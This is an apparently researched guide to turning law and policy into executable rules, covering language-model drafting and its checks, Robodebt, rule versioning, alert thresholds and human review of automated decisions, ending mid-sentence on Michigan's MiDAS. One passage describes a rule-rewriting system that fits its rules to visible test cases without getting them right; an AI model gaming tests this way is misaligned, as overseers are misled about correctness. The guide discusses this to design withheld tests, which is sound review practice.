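Amazon's documentation describes the tool's results as mathematically verifiable, and in one step they are. The other steps depend on judgements about meaning.

| Step | How it works | What a reviewer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the document into rules | A language model translates | Nothing is proved; the rules need review |
| Compare the rules with the document | The fidelity report links and scores them | A guide to where to look |
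| Turn a question and answer into values | Several language models translate separately, and the tool measures their agreement | Agreement is evidence, but all of them can be wrong |
| Check the values against the rules | A solver applies logic | The conclusion follows if the rules and values are right |

If an employee writes "I've been here for 2 years" and the models record two months instead of 24, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong length of service. AWS acknowledges that the translation step may contain errors. It also warns that a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. The tool might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

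### What drafts get wrong

A program that runs may still implement the law incorrectly. Lorenzo and colleagues trained several models on 416 provisions of French tax and benefits law paired with their Catala versions, then tested them on 89 others. The best model wrote valid Catala 93.3 per cent of the time. It scored 61.2 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which here measured how closely its code resembled a version written by people. Such scores are hard to interpret because harmless differences lower them. For example, one draft lost points for writing "up to 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May".

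Other differences could cause harm. For one housing benefit amount, the human version stopped applying before 1 October 2023, but the model's version continued to 31 December. Several drafts contained dates that appeared nowhere in the provision. Another draft left out an exception beginning "except in the case of" and was also invalid code, so a computer would have rejected it. The wrong dates are more dangerous because the program would run and pay people the wrong amount for three months. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest the code as a starting point for a lawyer and programmer working together, and don't claim it is usable as it stands.

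Models can also find the right passage but misstate its details. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracted 522 rules, or 427 after duplicates were removed, from four documents, including parts of the EU's AI Act and US health privacy law. In a human-checked sample, the system covered between 55 per cent of the relevant passages (the AI Act) and 76 per cent (the privacy law). Its F1 score for identifying passages that contained rules was between 0.75 and 0.84. The contents of the rules matched the human versions much less well, with average similarity between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap surely comes from differences in wording, as it did for the Australian coders who converted the Copyright Act, but a reviewer can't assume that all of it does.

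Removing duplicate rules can also remove legal requirements. Datla and colleagues' system extracted two rules from Article 10(5) of the AI Act. One required providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The other required their processing records to explain why sensitive data were necessary. The system merged the two, which the researchers defend by arguing that both express one obligation. A data protection lawyer could well disagree, because a provider might do the analysis but leave it out of the processing records. Reviewers should therefore see the list of merged rules as well as the final set.

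A prototype at Erste Bank in Austria shows how automatic filtering could also remove a needed rule. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and all five included the 16 that an expert considered critical. But the system discarded any paragraph whose required information it could not find in a sample loan application. If account managers had been omitting a required document for years, this filter might have removed the rule that would have exposed the omission. Most of the paragraphs were indeed irrelevant, such as those on who may approve a loan, but someone should read the discarded ones.

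Repeated runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that misreads a paragraph may misread it the same way five times. When the bank's system applied 36 rules to 11 real applications, it correctly marked 11 of 13 known policy exceptions. In one of the two misses, it detected the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. It also found problems that people had overlooked, including missing collateral. An expert reviewed only selected findings, so the number of false alarms is unknown, though Voboril says the system tended to flag too much. In the bank's system, the language model judges each application against each rule, whereas PolicyGuard uses a fixed formula.

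### When a model checks its own draft

Many systems use a language model to criticise and repair the draft. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one part turns legal provisions into code and another scores the code and returns comments, for up to ten rounds. The finished system found violations with an F1 of 90.7 under the EU's AI Act, 61.2 under the GDPR and 55.3 under South Korea's privacy law, whose articles refer to each other most often. A small, older model supplied the facts of each case, so the scores reflect errors in reading the cases as well as errors in the rules.

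Some checking was essential, because the code would not run without it, but more checking did not always improve the results. After 14 rounds, F1 had fallen by 1.5 points for the AI Act, 12.7 for the GDPR and 16.3 for the Korean law. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their loop certifies a well-formed procedure, but not that the code preserves the meaning of the law.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that checks drafted rules in two steps. A fixed program rejects drafts with faulty syntax, contradictions or rules that have no effect. A language model then judges whether the meaning matches the instructions. A reviewer can trust the fixed program to catch the first set of faults, but the check on meaning is less certain because it relies on one model's assessment of another's output.

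### The circular check

Asking the model what its rule means is the most misleading check. Suppose the model has applied the savings limit only to families with young children or older people, while the agency's lawyer has decided that it covers everyone. The lawyer asks for an explanation in plain English, and the model repeats the household rule almost word for word, including the final "unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros". The explanation matches the source text, so the lawyer approves the rule. The engine then pays the couple with an income of 1,200 euros and savings of 12,000 euros, whom the lawyer's reading excludes.

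The model may simply have repeated the source text. Showing it only the code would help with some mistakes, such as "under five", which would probably appear in the explanation. This wouldn't necessarily help here, because the sentence is a fair description of both versions of the code.

A stricter method is the round trip, in which a model turns the explanation back into code and a solver compares the two versions. A mismatch exposes the ambiguity if the model interprets "unless" differently the second time, but if it makes the same wrong assumption both times, the versions match and the wrong rule passes. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) improves on the basic method by tracing a failure to one translation step and repairing only that step. Even then, agreement between the two versions doesn't show that either matches what the lawmakers meant.

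In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had language models explain 587 policies that control who can open files on Amazon's cloud, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone, and then explain the rebuilt version. For the models designed to reason step by step, the two explanations were between 90.7 and 96.0 per cent similar on average. But the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests as the originals ranged from 36.0 per cent for the worst of these models to 93.7 per cent for the best. A reviewer comparing the explanations would have missed many of the differences. Newer models would probably do better, but near-identical explanations would still be poor evidence that two policies allow the same requests.

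A plain-language version supplied with the rule has the same weakness. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the approach behind Amazon's checks as generating formal expressions together with natural-language alternatives. If the same misreading produced both, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### Whether experts notice the errors

No published experiment appears to have tested how many planted errors lawyers or compliance officers find in model-drafted business rules. The most similar studies mostly measure reviewers' impressions. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants made 120 assessments of software specifications that two families of models had drafted from food safety law. They rated the drafts highly for clarity, completeness and time saved, but their comments identified omitted clauses and invented details. A high completeness rating is therefore weak evidence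 that a rule is ready to approve.

Reviewers with legal training can also mistake a well-written draft for a sound one. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The judgments looked formally correct and well written, and the examining jury at first took them to be legally valid, but it later found serious weaknesses in their substance. A compliance officer who has to approve forty drafted rules in an afternoon may not read closely enough to find such weaknesses.

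An organisation also cannot simply hand the review to another model. *LegalScope* (November 2026) compared automatic scores with those of two practising Chinese lawyers on 280 answers about real cases. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was only 0.31 for individual answers but 0.70 for each model's average score. Automatic scoring may therefore help a bank choose a drafting model, but it is a poor basis for approving a single rule. The errors are also hard to spot, because the faulty answers were fluent and cited plausible rules but relied on one that was too broad or lacked a condition.

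The best evidence that reviewers can do better comes from a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, in which participants reviewed changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest task, they were right 39 per cent of the time when they read the raw policy and 93 per cent when they had a checked summary. To produce the summary, a fixed program calculates exactly which requests the policy allows, and a language model shortens the result. The program then measures how closely the short version matches the original set of requests and rejects it if the match is too poor. The task was narrower than interpreting a statute, and the summaries use a notation for text patterns that few lawyers would recognise. But the size of the improvement suggests that the way a draft is presented greatly affects how well people review it.

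### Breaking the circle

For the household rule, an agency can get a similar benefit without a language model. A programmer runs the engine on all 12 combinations of income, household and savings and gives the lawyer the completed table. The lawyer sees "qualifies" for a childless couple with a low income and high savings, regardless of the explanation. The agency still needs boundary tests. For larger rules, the programmer can limit the tables to provisions with exceptions.

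Settling the difficult clauses and the expected results before seeing the draft is as useful with a model as with a human programmer, although it uses some of the time the model saved. This works only for ambiguities that somebody has noticed, but a model can help find more. AWS suggests a prompt that tells the model to list ambiguities and note whether each rule is stated in the document or inferred from it. The lawyer can add this list to their own with little effort. It isn't a safe basis for deciding which rules to skip, because it will omit any clause the model misread without flagging an ambiguity.

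Two models from different developers can also draft the rules separately, and a solver can then look for a household that the two drafts treat differently. The lawyer can then decide a concrete case instead of comparing two pages of code. Agreement between the drafts may be even weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between two human teams, because models trained on much the same text may share more misreadings than two lawyers would.

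The expert should withhold some tests from a system that rewrites rules until they pass. An agency might give the system 30 households as test cases and withhold ten others, including the couple with 12,000 euros in savings. If the new rules pass the 30 but fail some of the ten, the system has fitted the rules to the tests without getting them right. Once the system has seen the ten, the expert needs new ones.

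## Challenging, changing and releasing a rule

Checks before release miss some errors, and laws change afterwards, so an organisation needs a way to turn an objection into a corrected rule. Somebody must answer each objection by a set date, and somebody must be able to suspend the rule until then. Australia's Robodebt scheme had neither safeguard. It ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had advised before it began that its central calculation was unlawful. Correcting one rule can break others, and other software can break a rule that nobody has touched.

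### From objection to corrected rule

Families, caseworkers, welfare advisers, lawyers and programmers may all notice that a rule is wrong, so all of them should be able to object. They shouldn't have to know which line is faulty. A description of the case and the expected result is enough to start with, such as "Youngest child five, income 1,800 euros, savings 3,000 euros, refused, should qualify". Colorado's caseworkers had no way to object like this, and they entered fictitious data to get around faulty rules.

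The household agency might use the following route. The time limits are only suggestions, because none of the general laws described earlier sets a deadline for correcting a rule.

| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the case and find the rule that decided it | Benefits specialist | 2 working days |
| Decide whether to suspend the rule | Any senior benefits lawyer | 3 working days |
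| Answer the objection in writing | A lawyer who did not settle the original interpretation | 20 working days |
| Correct and test the rule | Programmer, using the lawyer's expected results | Set in the answer |
| Approve the change | Official responsible for the benefit | Before release |
| Release it | Someone who did not write it | On the approved date |
| Reopen earlier cases | Benefits specialist | Within 30 days of the answer |

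The answer to an objection should go in the interpretation record, even if the objection fails, because the next person to raise the same point will need it. If nobody answers by the deadline, the objection should go automatically to the head of the agency, because otherwise an awkward one could be left unanswered indefinitely.

An organisation can usually suspend a disputed rule without switching off the whole engine. If a reviewer objects that a benefits engine uses "under five" instead of "under six", the agency can hold only the refusals of households whose youngest child is five and send those cases to a caseworker. Whether to pay in the meantime depends on which mistake would do more harm. A benefits agency might pay provisionally, while a bank with a doubtful sanctions rule would hold the affected payments until someone had checked them. Trading firms in the EU already have to give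 compliance staff quick access to a stop control, and a benefits lawyer could have a similar one.

The person with this power should not wait for certainty. Australia's employment department had draft legal advice on its automatic cancellations by March 2024 but didn't pause them until July, two months before the advice became final. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the outside lawyers' first warning justified a pause, but thought the draft advice clearly did. By continuing the cancellations, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that it was wrong.

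The pause also did not cover a different section of the same Act, under which another 45 people automatically lost their payments. The department did not pause that section until late September. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a letter sent to a job seeker in February 2025 still warned that another failure could lead to cancellation. A suspension order should therefore list every rule that can produce the same result, along with the letters and staff guidance that mention that result.

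### Legal objections in the Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was meant to recover benefits that the Australian government believed it had overpaid. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose somebody earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 26,000 dollars in all, then lost the job, claimed a benefit for the second half and correctly reported no income while on it. Averaging spread the 26,000 dollars over the whole year at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden 13,000 dollars of income during the 13 fortnights on the benefit. If the benefit was 500 dollars a fortnight and an income of 1,000 dollars ruled it out (both figures are invented), the agency would demand 6,500 dollars from somebody who owed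 nothing.

The tax figure and the division were correct, but the rule was wrong to rely on average income. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average shows only if the income is steady. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the agency invited people to disprove the inference and demanded repayment if they could not. Some of the supposed overpayments dated back to the 2010–2011 tax year.

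The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the idea in 2014. They advised in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. In March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

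Later objections also failed. By the end of 2016 critics were publicly objecting to the averaging, some suggested it was unlawful, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice and some newer advice, and falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014. The Royal Commission found that the newer advice was incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

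People who appealed against their debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and nobody was required to check whether the same reasoning applied to other people's debts. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017 the Department of Social Services' legal team was seeking advice to justify averaging.

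The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. That was almost five years after the first advice. By the end of November the government had stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner expressed dismay at the dishonesty and collusion that had kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. The Royal Commission referred six people for investigation, and in March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had acted corruptly and four had not. It referred neither of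 the two to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

An organisation can strengthen legal objections by blocking release until a lawyer outside the project withdraws the objection in writing. This wouldn't stop an official determined to mislead, but somebody would have to sign a statement explaining why the objection no longer applied, and others could check it. An overcautious lawyer could hold up a lawful change for months, though a deadline for an independent opinion would limit the delay. The Solicitor-General could have given such an opinion in 2015.

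### People already decided under the old rule

Correcting a rule doesn't help people it has already harmed. If the household agency discovers the "under five" error, it can rerun old applications, find the families it wrongly refused, and pay them without waiting for a claim. Families who never applied won't be in the files, so the agency also needs to publish the mistake. If the agency overpaid some households because of an error, the official responsible for the benefit has to decide, within the law, whether to ask for the money back.

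Compensation is harder to decide when the correct rule calls for judgement. The Australian employment department argued that some of the 964 people affected by its unlawful cancellations would have lost their payments anyway if an official had considered their cases properly. It offered compensation only to the people it thought would have kept their payments. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of about 873,000 dollars.

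The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who disagreed with the department had to supply evidence about events up to three years earlier, and the first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. Anyone with further losses, such as borrowing costs, had to make a separate claim. The department's argument has some logic, since a person who would lawfully have lost the payment is arguably no worse off. But the department failed to make the lawful decision, and nobody can now say with much confidence what an official would have decided in 2022. Repaying everyone the four weeks of support they lost would have been simpler. At the department's average payment of about 1,445 dollars, paying the people it left out would have cost roughly 450,000 dollars more.

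Some of the other paused cancellations restarted in October 2026, and The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups still had legal concerns. Around the same time, the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

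Robodebt cost far more. The scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government cancelled the debts and promised to repay what it had collected. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. The new payments, due before the end of 2026, will be tax-free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

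### Who writes and who approves

Separation of duties means that the person who writes a rule cannot approve or release it alone. It guards against fraud, such as a programmer adding a condition to benefit a relative, but more often it catches ordinary mistakes. A small organisation can manage with two people, as long as neither approves their own work. In an emergency, one person should be able to suspend a rule alone, but not to introduce a new one.

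Who should write the rules is less clear. Some organisations let compliance officers or benefits specialists edit them directly, so nothing is lost in explaining the law to a programmer. In the bankruptcy experiment described earlier, much of what the legal experts knew never reached the code. Direct editing is also quick because it avoids waiting for a programmer, which matters if a wrong limit causes families to be refused every day.

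The case for leaving edits to engineers is that a small change can have distant effects. For example, raising the household income limit from 1,500 to 1,600 euros means changing three cells in the five-row decision table shown earlier. If a specialist updates rows 3 and 4 but forgets row 2, no row will fit a household with an income of 1,550 euros, and families with young children who used to qualify will get no result. Engineers are more likely to expect such effects and to have tools that detect them.

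When engineers write rules and lawyers approve them, approval can become a formality. Escher and colleagues cite interviews in which lawyers in the technology sector were reluctant to get involved in design for fear of obstructing progress. A lawyer with that fear may approve a change that looks technical without asking what it does.

There seems to be little evidence comparing edits by specialists with edits by engineers, so the choice depends mostly on the kind of edit. Specialists can safely change numbers, dates and lists in a draft if software runs the tests automatically and a second specialist approves the result. Engineers should make changes to a rule's structure, such as adding an exception, and the specialist should supply the expected results. The Dutch tax administration divides the work in a similar way. Nobody should edit the live version.

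### Versions, effective dates and rollback

Each released rule needs a version number, and nobody should be able to alter a version after release. An agency should also record which version produced each decision. Otherwise, if it finds a fault in version 14, it can't tell which families the fault affected. When Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks assess a chatbot answer, the result identifies the rules behind it and their version, and AWS recommends keeping the supporting rules for audits.

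A version also needs an effective date, separate from its release date. Suppose the household limit rises to 1,600 euros for benefits from January 2027, and a childless couple in their forties has an income of 1,550 euros and savings of 3,000 euros.

| Month the benefit is for | Date of the decision | Limit that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 20 December 2026 | 1,500 euros | Does not qualify |
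| December 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 1,500 euros | Does not qualify |
| January 2027 | 20 December 2026 | 1,600 euros | Qualifies |
| January 2027 | 10 January 2027 | 1,600 euros | Qualifies |

An engine that always uses the newest rule gets the second row wrong. One that switches limits on 1 January based on the date of the decision also gets the third row wrong. The agency has to keep both limits available, possibly for years, because appeals about December 2026 may arrive in 2028. Here the month of the benefit determines which limit applies, but another law might use the date of application. Which date to use is a legal question, so a lawyer should answer it before anyone writes the change.

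Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one is faulty. It is usually the fastest way to stop the damage, but it doesn't undo the decisions already made. The earlier version may also be unlawful by then. If the release with the 1,600 limit has a fault in February 2027 and the agency goes back to 1,500, it would refuse households that the law now entitles to the benefit. The agency would do better to keep the new limit and send the affected cases to caseworkers until the programmer has fixed the fault. If it does roll back, it also has to restore any tables and form questions that changed with the rule.

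### Raising the income limit from 1,500 to 1,600 euros

Before anybody edits the rule, the lawyer should write down whose results ought to change. For the new limit, that is households that meet all three of these conditions:

- an income from 1,500 to below 1,600 euros
- no child under six and no person over 65
- savings of no more than 10,000 euros

They should go from "does not qualify" to "qualifies". Households in the same income band with a young child or an older person already qualify up to 2,000 euros if their savings are low enough. Those with larger savings stay excluded, under the reading in the interpretation record.

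The team first runs the regression tests, which are the test cases from earlier releases. Most should give the same results as before. Before the run, the lawyer changes the expected results only for cases in the affected group. The boundary tests at 1,499.99 and 1,500 euros move to 1,599.99 and 1,600 euros, but the old pair still applies to months before January 2027.

Skipping these tests can harm people even when the repair is small. In 2023 the Australian employment department released fixes for two errors that kept job seekers in a "penalty zone" for too long. The fixes caused another error, which kept people in the zone after officials had removed a demerit from their record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that 73 people received 99 wrong penalties as a result. A test case with one removed demerit would probably have caught the new error.

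The next step is an impact run, in which the old and new versions both process the same past applications as if the new limit had already applied. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Household | Past applications | Results that should change | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 1,500 euros | 8,200 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,500 to below 1,600, no young child or older person, savings within the limit | 640 | 640 | 637 |
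| 1,500 to below 1,600, no young child or older person, savings too high | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 to below 1,600, with a young child or older person | 510 | 0 | 0 |
| Income of 1,600 euros or more | 10,565 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 640 | 641 |

Seven results are wrong. Four households below the old limit had their results change although they should already have qualified, and three households whose results should have changed did not. A manager who saw only the totals, 641 changes against a predicted 640, might well approve the release.

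The team should treat every such difference as a defect until somebody explains it. Here the four households have incomes between 1,499.50 and 1,499.99 euros, and the three have incomes between 1,599.50 and 1,599.99. The engine rounds income to whole euros, so it treats 1,499.70 as 1,500 and 1,599.70 as 1,600. The fault is older than the new limit, and the agency owes money to the four households it wrongly refused last year.

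The impact run misses some of the people the rounding affects. Both versions refuse a family with a young child and an income of 1,999.70 euros, so the run shows no difference for them. Once the team understands the fault, it should correct the rounding in a separate version, with its own prediction and run, and only then raise the limit. If both changes go into one version, it becomes much harder to tell which differences are defects.

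The run should also include every other rule that uses the changed value. Suppose a programmer named 1,500 euros the "low income limit" and used it for both the household benefit and a heating grant. Raising the limit for the household benefit would also make more people eligible for the heating grant, and a run limited to household benefit applications would not show this.

### Tuning an alert threshold

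The law sets the figure of 1,600 euros, but banks have to work out the right figure themselves for many of the rules they use to detect money laundering. Suppose a bank raises an alert when a customer's cash deposits in one week total 20,000 dollars or more. Investigators will waste time on shopkeepers depositing legitimate takings if the threshold is too low, and miss launderers if it is too high. To check the threshold, the bank has to examine cases both above and below it.

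In "above-the-line" testing, staff take a sample of alerts just over the threshold, say from 20,000 to 22,000 dollars, and count how many were worth investigating. In "below-the-line" testing, they take customers with deposits from 18,000 to 20,000 dollars, who raised no alert, and investigate them as if they had. With invented results from 100 cases on each side:

| Suspicious cases above the line | Suspicious cases below the line | What the bank should do |
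|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | Lower the threshold and sample again further down |
| 9 | 0 | Probably leave it |
| 0 | 0 | Consider raising it, after a larger sample |

Finding nothing suspicious in 100 cases is weak evidence for the change in the last row, as it was when sampling decisions for errors. The change is still tempting, because a higher threshold means less work. Even if 3 per cent of the customers in that range were suspicious, about one sample in twenty would contain none. In a range with 5,000 customers a month, 3 per cent is 150 people.

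The value of the samples depends on how carefully investigators examine them. An investigator who knows that a case fell below the line and triggered no alert may give it only a quick look. Mixing the two samples and hiding which side of the line each case came from reduces that problem. The people who work through the alerts shouldn't make the final decision on the threshold, especially if they have a backlog like Block's. Whoever does decide should record the samples, results and reasons, and repeat the test regularly, since launderers can change the size of their deposits.

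Some thresholds can't be set by tuning. For example, no sample could have justified Block's 1 per cent threshold for wallets with terrorist connections, however few suspicious cases it found. A compliance officer should ask whether the law allows any tolerance before looking at the samples.

### Clinical alerts that broke unnoticed

A rule can also stop working when nobody meant to change it. Hospitals have some of the best published evidence, because their record systems use rules to warn doctors about missing tests and unsuitable drugs. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

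- An alert reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. It stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code.
- An alert about testing children for lead stopped working after somebody accidentally edited the rule.
- A software upgrade set off numerous false alerts.
- A fault in an outside drug classification system caused an alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one.

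Only the lead alert involved an edit to the rule itself, and that case is a good reason not to let anyone edit the live version. In the amiodarone case, a doctor who compared the rule with the medical guideline would have found nothing wrong with its logic. The problem was that the rule checked for a code the hospital no longer gave to new prescriptions. Such a failure can also be hard to spot from the number of alerts, which may fall only gradually as patients whose records still contain the old code continue to trigger the rule.

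Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93 per cent had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had them at least once a year. The survey was small and preliminary, and people who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, but the problem is clearly not confined to one hospital. In a later collection of cases, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), user reports were the most common way of discovering a fault. That is worrying because doctors may not notice when a warning they weren't expecting fails to appear, although they will complain about one that appears for the wrong patient.

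The household agency could have the same problem if the population register changed its format for dates of birth. The engine might then fail to work out children's ages and treat every household as having no young child, even though the encoded rule was still "under six". The agency should rerun its regression tests whenever a connected system changes, using the live connections as well as stored data. It should also count results by reason every week. If refusals for "no young child or older person" double in a week when the rule hasn't changed, somebody should check the incoming data.

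## Reviewing and overriding individual decisions

Organisations have people review individual decisions, and let them override the result, to catch wrong facts and make judgements that a rules engine cannot. The research gives little reason to expect people to catch errors just because a policy requires it. They seem to do best when they know something the system doesn't and have time to use it.

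### Whether people correct automated decisions

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume, without evidence, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

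One obstacle is automation bias, which produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a caseworker doesn't look into a suspicious file because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, the caseworker confirms the software's refusal even though the birth certificate in the file contradicts it. Green cites studies in which experts showed the bias and in which it persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Explaining the software's recommendations doesn't reliably help either, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong ones more.

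People also override good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when the judge decides. Someone reviewing a decision about a household benefit can usually check it against the family's documents and the law, so Green's findings about harmful overrides may apply less to written rules. Automation bias is more likely to apply, because researchers have found it with many kinds of automated system.

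The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment with professionals in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither.

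Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, though most would have earned more by always taking its advice. Yet participants using the discriminatory AI favoured men, while those deciding alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no gender bias but were still biased over nationality. People can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias, so a high override rate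 doesn't prove that reviewers are careful.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the professionals had no relevant facts that the AI lacked, and they couldn't phone an applicant or ask for a document. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they added value by assessing a candidate's particular situation. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

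*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of more than a hundred studies whose results fit this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better and improved it where the people were. A rule engine is more reliable than a caseworker at comparing 1,499.99 with 1,500, so asking the caseworker to repeat the comparison mostly adds mistakes. But the caseworker is much more likely than the engine to notice that a bank statement belongs to somebody else.

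### Cigna's denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. Cigna pays the claim if the codes match and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica and another news organisation, Cigna's doctors used this process to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that "we literally click and submit" and that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

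Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and it complained of media misrepresentations in a press release (Cigna, 2023). In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that 94 per cent of the claims are paid automatically. It says that nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that its medical directors review the claims that don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

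Cigna's reply gives useful context but omits how long a doctor spends on a denial. The 94 per cent are claims that no doctor needed to see. Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms, and repeated this in a court filing (Cigna, 2025). This makes no difference to oversight, because a list of permitted codes is still a written rule.

No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found, on Cigna's uncontradicted evidence, that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge let other plaintiffs continue to sue for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, partly because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate medical need, Courthouse News reported. Under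 the timetable proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

One patient's appeal shows what a reviewer can miss by signing quickly. A Maryland man with persistent bone pain had a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent doctor then read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The appeal corrected only that bill, so if other patients were having the test for the same reason, someone also needed to review the list of diagnoses.

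### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes created these discrepancies itself by spreading a person's earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to an online account they had stopped using.

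The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

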